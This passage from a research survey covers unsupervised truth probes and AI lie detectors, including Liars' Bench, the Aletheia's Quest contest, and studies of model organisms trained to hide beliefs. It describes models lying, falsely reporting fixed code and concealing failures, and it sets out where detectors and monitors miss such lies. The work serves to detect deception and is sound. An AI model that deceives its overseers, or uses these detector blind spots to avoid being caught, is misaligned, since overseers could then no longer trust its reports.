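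### VINC-S and the value of consistency

A year before Cluster-Norm, Laurito had worked on a different way to make CCS more robust. In spring 2023 he joined a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere that developed VINC-S, short for Variance, Invariance, Negative Covariance and Supervision. Like CRC-TPC, it looks for a single direction w in the activations, and it chooses the unit vector that maximises

wᵀ(αA_var + βA_inv + γA_cons + σA_sup)w

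A_var rewards high variance, A_inv rewards giving paraphrases of a statement the same score, A_cons rewards opposite scores for a statement and its negation, and A_sup rewards separating true from false examples where labels exist. The four weights set the relative importance of these properties. The best direction is the top eigenvector of the combined matrix, which can be computed directly, without the random starting points of CCS. CRC-TPC is the special case with equal weight on variance and consistency and none on the other two.

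The team tested VINC-S on Quirky Models, a benchmark of 12 tasks. Its models are fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer truthfully when "Alice" does. The team trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. This test is closer to the intended use than ordinary question answering is, because the model's output is wrong and the training questions are easier than the test questions.

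The experiments measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. Averaged over all layers, the best versions of VINC-S reached 0.648. A simple supervised method, which takes the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, reached 0.63, and CRC-TPC reached 0.611. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". The contrast pairs complicated the test by putting the probes at a position in the text that the models' fine-tuning had not covered.

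Paraphrase invariance helped slightly at most. Surprisingly, the consistency term hurt performance when the team averaged over all layers. The variance term helped, although the team had expected it to be useless because it had no principled justification. Farquhar and colleagues had also doubted the value of consistency. They found that CCS and CRC-TPC agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict, and argued that consistency could contribute little to CCS because CRC-TPC ignores it. But the variance identity behind both VINC-S and Cluster-Norm shows that CRC-TPC rewards consistency too.

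### Why CCS gives different answers each time

Schouten and Bloem studied the unreliability of CCS in November 2025. They trained it from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. On some datasets, every run gave nearly the same accuracy. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%.

Their replacement also has an exact solution. For a direction n, let a and b be the projections of the two members of a pair, after centring. If the pair is consistent, a and b have opposite signs and their sum is small. The method therefore compares the size of the sums with the size of the individual projections:

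Σ(a + b)² − Σ(a² + b²) = 2Σab

The best direction, again an eigenvector, makes this as negative as possible. A pair with projections 3 and −3 contributes −18, while a pair with 0.1 and −0.1 contributes −0.02, so the method still favours prominent directions. A second version divides the two sums instead of subtracting them. It gives both pairs a score of 0, the best possible, which removes the preference for large projections. The two versions performed similarly overall.

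Both versions matched CCS on the datasets where it was reliable. When CCS results varied widely between runs, the two versions usually scored between its worst and best runs, and the subtraction version scored 82% on SNLI. The eigenvalues, which measure how consistent each direction is, also explain this variation. One direction was clearly the most consistent on the reliable datasets, but several were about equally consistent on the others, so CCS could find different directions depending on its starting point.

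The exact solution removes the randomness, but someone must still decide which direction represents truth. On COPA, the dataset where the most consistent direction tracked whether events were pleasant or unpleasant, the second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run. Schouten and Bloem worked out what the first direction meant by reading examples, and they needed labels to measure the second's accuracy.

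The quantity 2Σab is the VINC-S consistency term on its own, up to sign and scale. The two projects' results seem to conflict on whether that term is useful, but they come from different tests. Schouten and Bloem scored probes on the kind of data used to train them, while VINC-S was tested on transfer from truthful answers to untruthful ones and from easy questions to hard ones. A consistent direction can do well on data like its training data and still transfer badly.

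The same ambiguity affects newer uses of CCS. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied it to matched harmful and safe statements in 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. They wanted to measure whether a model's internal representations treat such statements as opposites. One of their two metrics, the Contradiction Index, is

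p(safe, yes) × p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) × p(harmful, no)

where, for example, p(safe, yes) is the probe's output for the safe statement followed by "Yes". If the probe gives 0.92 for agreeing with the safe statement and 0.14 for agreeing with the harmful one, with complementary values for "No", the index is about 0.20. With 0.85 and 0.88 it is about 0.77, which indicates a contradiction.

Some of their pairs differ only by the word "not", so a probe might detect the word instead of the meaning. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores fell only in models whose representations had separated harmful from safe statements well, which suggests that those models were using the negation. Other pairs contrast a hostile stereotype with a positive statement about the same group. The two statements in these pairs also differ in how pleasant they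 are, the feature that misled the probe on COPA.

### Labelling without a probe

The strongest results for unsupervised methods since Cluster-Norm come from a method that does not read activations at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of true/false labels that make sense together according to the model. It gives each set of labels a score:

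U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability is high when the model assigns a high probability to each example's label after seeing all the other examples with their labels. Contradictions are violations of simple rules, such as that two different answers to a mathematics problem cannot both be correct. Without the contradiction term, giving every example the same label could score well.

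The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions between labels. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes still keeps the change, but less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels or use them as examples in its prompt.

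| Dataset | CCS | ICM | Training on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Alpaca (which reply is more helpful and harmless) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The figures are percentages, and the reference labels for Alpaca came from single human annotators. CCS was given its best layer and the better of its two possible orientations, but it still scored at least 10 points lower than ICM. The two methods are not entirely comparable, because CCS reads a fixed model with a linear probe, whereas ICM here trains the model itself. ICM therefore improves a model's answers, but it does not provide an outside check on whether a given answer matches what the model knows.

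Wen and colleagues presented mutual predictability as a response to the objection that many features satisfy simple consistency rules, but it still depends on prominent features. They built a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way of guessing this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

Canavan and colleagues examined the more worrying case, where a model represents the right concept but another one is more prominent. They tested probes, a prompting method that produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with less compute, and methods that train on easy labelled questions. On the mathematics problems, the professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points, while changes in punctuation or verb tense had much smaller effects. On political statements, nearly every method sorted the statements by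 left and right, even when the model was asked whether they were factually correct. The only exceptions were probes that combined many principal components.

Another of their experiments bears on the prediction that normalization erases knowledge when every pair has the same answer. When all the training solutions were correct, CCS and CRC-TPC did get significantly worse. But when all of them were incorrect, both did as well as on balanced data or better, which the researchers had not expected. An unbalanced cluster may sometimes do less damage than the algebra implies, but a researcher without labels would not know which case applied.

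## Lie detection: the definition, the contest and its results

A false statement may be an honest mistake, so a lie detector must determine whether the model believed what it said. Burns and colleagues had no suitable test for this. In November 2025 Laurito, Kieron Kretschmar, Sharan Maiya and Samuel Marks released one, Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies for comparing lie detectors. Cadenza Labs used the same definition of a lie for its 2026 contest, Aletheia's Quest.

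### What counts as a lie

Cadenza Labs counts an assistant as lying if it states something it believes to be false, a definition taken from a 2009 article by the philosopher Don Fallis. *Red Team* (Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs, 2026), the contest's call for datasets, gives the example of a model that sees its tests fail and then writes "I fixed the code, it runs now". Under this definition, a false statement that the model believes is only a mistake, and the model's intentions don't matter.

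Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so the group infers them from consistent answers in settings without direct pressure to lie. Suppose a model always names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked neutrally, but names Sydney when told to mislead the user. The second answer is a lie because it contradicts the belief inferred from the neutral answers. If those answers had varied between the two cities, there would be no stable belief to contradict.

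This assumes that the belief stays the same when the setting changes. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define lying more strictly, requiring the model to know, in the context where it lies, that it is lying. They point out that Liars' Bench counts a statement as a lie if the model holds the contrary belief in any context. The difference matters for role-play, where a model may sincerely adopt a character's beliefs. Hänni raised a similar worry about simulated speakers.

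Liars' Bench sorts lies by what they are about and why the model tells them. A lie can be about the world (such as a trivia answer) or about the model itself (such as its abilities or past actions). A lie is "encouraged" if instructions, role-play or a goal in the prompt push the model towards it, and "inherent" if the model learned the behaviour in training.

### How detectors did on Liars' Bench

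Liars' Bench contains 72,863 examples in seven datasets. Four open-weight (downloadable) models wrote the replies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports how one of the benchmark's standard detectors performed on Llama-3.3-70B. The detector is a linear probe trained on statements that a model produced under honest and deceptive instructions. AUROC here measures how well a detector ranks lies above honest replies.

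| Dataset | What the lie is about | Why the model lies | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing-Game | Itself | Encouraged | 1.00 |
| Instructed-Deception | The world | Encouraged | 0.95 |
| Insider-Trading | Itself | Encouraged | 0.93 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | The world | Inherent | 0.41 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Itself | Inherent | 0.12 |

On Llama, the probe did well on every encouraged lie and worse than guessing on the inherent ones, as expected from its training data. But the reason for lying can't explain all the failures, because the same kind of probe averaged only 0.527 on Gemma-3-27B, whose three datasets contain only encouraged lies.

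In the Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has been shown to know. The probe's score of 0.12 means it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. When Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe the same way on a deeper layer, it scored 0.936, but most of this may come from wording. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, while most honest answers are not, so flagging every denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Among replies that all read "I do not know the answer.", the deeper probe scored 0.779, while the best 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733.

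Although the deeper probe ranked replies well, it caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies. A language model judging the transcript was the strongest detector on Liars' Bench overall, but it could not detect these lies either.

### How the contest worked

Aletheia's Quest was designed to test which methods detect lies best, and how much access to a model's internals improves detection over text alone. If that access helps little, an outside auditor could check a model through an ordinary text interface.

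Laurito and Kretschmar were the scientific leads. Cadenza Labs ran the contest with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service at Northeastern University that runs open models remotely and lets researchers read their internals. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the contest, with support from Amazon Web Services. Cadenza Labs says nine independent teams made the datasets. The organisers offered each team a $10,000 stipend and up to $2,000 in computing, plus $15,000 if its data met the agreed specification. The models had to generate the lies themselves, and the organisers preferred kinds of lies that Liars' Bench did not cover.

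The contest began on June 29, 2026 and lasted about a month. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, question the suspect model (the one that might have lied) and use a smaller trusted model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. In the white-box track, it could also read the suspect's activations and output probabilities. The suspects were Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, with 27 to 120 billion parameters, and fine-tuned versions of them. Some of the fine-tuned versions were model organisms, which researchers train to show a behaviour such as lying. Detectors had no internet access and at most 30 minutes for each dataset of 400 conversations.

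For three weeks, the public leaderboard ranked entries by balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest replies. It then switched to AUROC, which needs no threshold. The final ranking used average AUROC on hidden test data. The $50,000 in prizes covered the top ten places in each track, weekly leaders, and judges' awards for novelty and scalability. Thirty teams signed up, and 19 submitted a detector.

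### Validation results

EleutherAI entered a team and published a retrospective with its scores on the two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. The averages below are over the three model families.

| Detector | Track | Iris | Notus | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge model | Black-box | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Best baseline probe | White-box | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI | Black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
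| EleutherAI | White-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

On the last day, a team called SAIN overtook EleutherAI in both tracks, scoring about 0.95 in the black-box track and 0.97 in the white-box track. Both teams scored only about 0.02 higher with white-box access.

EleutherAI's black-box detector used the trusted judge in two phases:

1. The judge answered the user's question itself, without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrote that reply as a numbered list of factual claims, without the hedging and persona.
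2. The judge decided whether the reply was honest or deceptive. It did this twice, with the order of the two options swapped, to cancel any preference for the one listed first.

The white-box version used mostly the same method, but it also asked the suspect model to audit its own conversation as if it were someone else's and answer whether the final reply was honest. The detector weighted the relative probability of "no" and "yes" equally with the judge's score. A linear probe contributed only when the conversation involved tools and the judge found no claims it could check. EleutherAI suspects that most strong white-box entries were also black-box methods with a little extra signal. The small gap between the tracks therefore reflects how much these teams gained from model internals, which may be less than is possible.

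The team had reason to use probes sparingly. It tried more than ten variants during the contest, and many did well on development data but dropped towards chance on the leaderboard. Afterwards it ran the five probes it still had on a wider collection of deception datasets. Each did very well on some, but fell significantly below chance on at least one, giving lies lower deception scores than honest replies. EleutherAI thinks the probes detect real signals whose relation to lying changes with the setting. It would rather combine several narrow probes, such as one for factual inaccuracy and one for a change of mind, than rely on one general lie probe.

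### Judges that rely on their own knowledge

If a suspect model replies only "I don't know", the text doesn't reveal whether it is lying. EleutherAI tested whether a judge could tell anyway. It asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each, and kept 60 that the model always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. It then paired all 120 questions with the same apology for not knowing the answer. The apology was false for the first 60 questions and true for the others.

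Three judge models from different families scored between 0.66 and 0.76, well above chance. To find out how, the team removed the replies and asked Qwen 3.5 9B whether it knew the answer to each question. Its responses predicted which replies were labeled as lies about as well as the judges did. Whether Qwen could actually answer the question correctly was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among questions where Qwen had the same result, the judge did not separate lies from honest replies detectably better than chance.

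The likely explanation is that models learn from much of the same text, so a judge can use its own knowledge to estimate what the suspect knows. When one of the two models did not know an answer, the other also failed about 96% of the time, against a base rate of about 23%. The judges were estimating how hard the question was, which works only while judge and suspect know similar things. When the suspect claimed not to know something about itself, the judges had no outside fact to check and did no better than chance.

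A judge of this kind would be least useful for a model that knows more than the judge, which is the case that motivated CCS. The experiment also complicates the evidence for probes. Al Zami and colleagues compared identical denials, but the lies and the honest replies answered different questions, so they acknowledge that their probes may be responding to differences between the questions instead of to what the model knows.

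### Results on the hidden test data

The organisers ranked the final entries on ten hidden datasets. Al Zami and colleagues ran their own detectors on eight of these datasets and compared the results with the 30 published entries. The best entry averaged 0.868 over the eight, well below the leading validation scores. The table also includes a simple linear probe of the model's middle layer, trained on honest and deceptive instructions. The highest scores in the middle column may come from different teams.

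| Hidden dataset | Best white-box entry | Simple probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gender Secret, female | 0.992 | 0.895 |
| Gender Secret, male | 0.986 | 0.814 |
| Harm | 0.977 | 0.821 |
| AuditBench, self-promotion | 0.946 | 0.825 |
| AuditBench, hallucinated citations | 0.945 | 0.862 |
| AuditBench, animal welfare | 0.886 | 0.783 |
| Echoblast | 0.865 | 0.766 |
| Blood on the Clocktower | 0.610 | 0.505 |

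Blood on the Clocktower is a party game in which players bluff about secret roles. A judge can't check claims about those roles against general knowledge, which may be one reason no entry did much better than guessing.

The simple probe averaged 0.784 and placed fifth, so passive probes were more competitive here than expected from the validation baselines. The winning white-box entry used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript, the same idea as EleutherAI's extra step. EleutherAI's version uses the probabilities of the model's answers, so a white-box entry could win without reading a belief from activations.

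The white-box scores for the Qwen models may also be unreliable. A fine-tuned model's tendency to lie is stored in an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original model. The organisers fixed the contest's starter kit on July 22, and Al Zami and colleagues do not know whether the official white-box runs on these models applied the adapters. If the runs left them out, the detectors used activations from a model without the training that produced the lies, and the contest would understate how much a model's internals help in detecting lies.

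*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports a much larger benefit from access. With 100 labelled transcripts, detectors limited to the reply text had an average AUROC of 0.698, while those that could also read output probabilities and activations near the end of the network reached 0.924. With 3,000 transcripts, the figures were 0.863 and 0.981, so the additional access helped more when labelled data were scarce. These detectors had to learn from the transcripts, whereas contest entries could use a judge that could already answer many of the questions, so text-only detectors probably had a smaller disadvantage in the contest.

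### EleutherAI's criticisms

EleutherAI objects that the definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, as the traditional philosophical definition of lying does. In one Liars' Bench example, a model says that Ankara is in Turkey, says it will now give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. The benchmark labels this a lie, although no reader would be misled. The definition has the same problem with sarcasm, which can be literally false without being meant to deceive.

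A definition based on belief is easier to test, however, because researchers can ask the model what it believes but have no comparable way to establish what it intends. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), researchers at MATS and Anthropic, make a related defence, arguing that if a model says one thing when asked neutrally, says the opposite under pressure and insists on it when challenged, something has gone wrong whether or not one calls it lying. That argument does not justify the Ankara label, since that model admitted the truth in the same reply. Dataset makers could filter out such cases without measuring intent.

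EleutherAI also considered Iris too easy, because the baseline judge already had an AUROC of 0.961 on it. With one of the two validation datasets nearly solved, small differences on the leaderboard were weak evidence of how detectors would handle new kinds of lie. The judge still misclassified many Iris replies at its chosen threshold, with a balanced accuracy of only 0.821, but the contest's final measure was AUROC. A stronger reply to EleutherAI's criticism is that Iris did not decide the ranking. The hidden datasets were harder, and they included at least one on which every entry failed.

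The objection about omissions is harder to answer. In a long task, an AI agent may mislead its user by leaving out a failure or giving a distorted account, without making a false claim. The contest covered false reports by agents, such as claiming to have fixed code that still fails its tests. But an omission contains no statement to compare with a belief, so a labeller would have to decide what the model should have mentioned. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work, noting that a model can conceal a lot without saying anything false.

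### Models told to lie and models trained to lie

Most evidence for lie detectors comes from models that researchers instruct to lie. Models that have learned during training to conceal something are more worrying. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on both kinds.

For instructed lies, they used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then added one of 64 prompts that induce lying or one of 64 that encourage honesty. They tested 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. All four of their detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

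The researchers trained 13 model organisms to lie, using Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B as the base models. One type believes that the user is female. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine word forms. When asked directly about the user's gender, it writes in its chain of thought (the reasoning before its answer) that it knows the user is female and should deny it, and then it denies it. The researchers take this reasoning as evidence that the model holds the belief and hasn't just learned to deny it by reflex.

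On the original models told to lie, the three detectors that do not read the chain of thought had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to lie, it fell sharply:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy on trained lies |
|---|---|
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.50 |
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive statements | 0.52 |
| "Did-You-Lie" probe | 0.65 |
| Judge reading the chain of thought | 0.82 |

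The "Did-You-Lie" probe reads the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. It stayed accurate when the researchers induced the gender secret with a prompt and failed only when they trained the secret into the model, so the training itself seems to cause this probe's failure. The other two probes failed on the gender secret either way. The judge's advantage is partly an artefact, because the researchers selected for beliefs that were visible in the chain of thought. They see no easy way around this circularity, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires detecting the lie in some setting.

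Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of earlier model organisms and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. If a model lacks the belief, a detector that fails on it may not have missed a lie. The Liars' Bench team had checked its own models' beliefs, but when a new task depended on the user's gender, the Institute's models acted on the hidden belief much more often than the Liars' Bench models did.

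The drop on trained lies may also depend on how the probe was built. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested a probe on the Institute's Qwen 3.6 organisms and reports a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The newer probe was trained on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds and reads six layers and every token of the last exchange, instead of a single point. The comparison is imperfect because the older figure also averages in the Qwen 3.5 organisms.

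Hopkins and colleagues found that detectors can fail even when the model has not been trained to lie. They put pressure on models in 12 settings, such as role-play, flattery of a user's opinion and tests where a high score would lead to shutdown, and collected about 200,000 labelled replies. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to classify replies as lies or not. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Adding more types to the training data did not help. Detectors transferred between settings that looked alike, such as two in which the model claimed to lack an ability, which suggests that they had learned the form of each setting.

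Asking a larger model often worked better, and Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. Models also spotted lies better when asked about another AI's conversation than when asked whether they had lied themselves, which fits the success of self-auditing in the contest. EleutherAI found that this approach worked well for Qwen 3.5 27B but not for Gemma or Nemotron.

Cooney and colleagues mostly read activations and output probabilities, while Hopkins and colleagues trained models to give a verdict. Hopkins and colleagues say that methods based on internal representations might generalize better than theirs. They also had trouble establishing which replies were lies. GPT-5 changed about 25% of the original labels when it reviewed them with full information about each case, and 46% in the setting where models judged messages presented as their own. Some of the models' apparent errors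 on new types of lie may therefore be errors in the labels.
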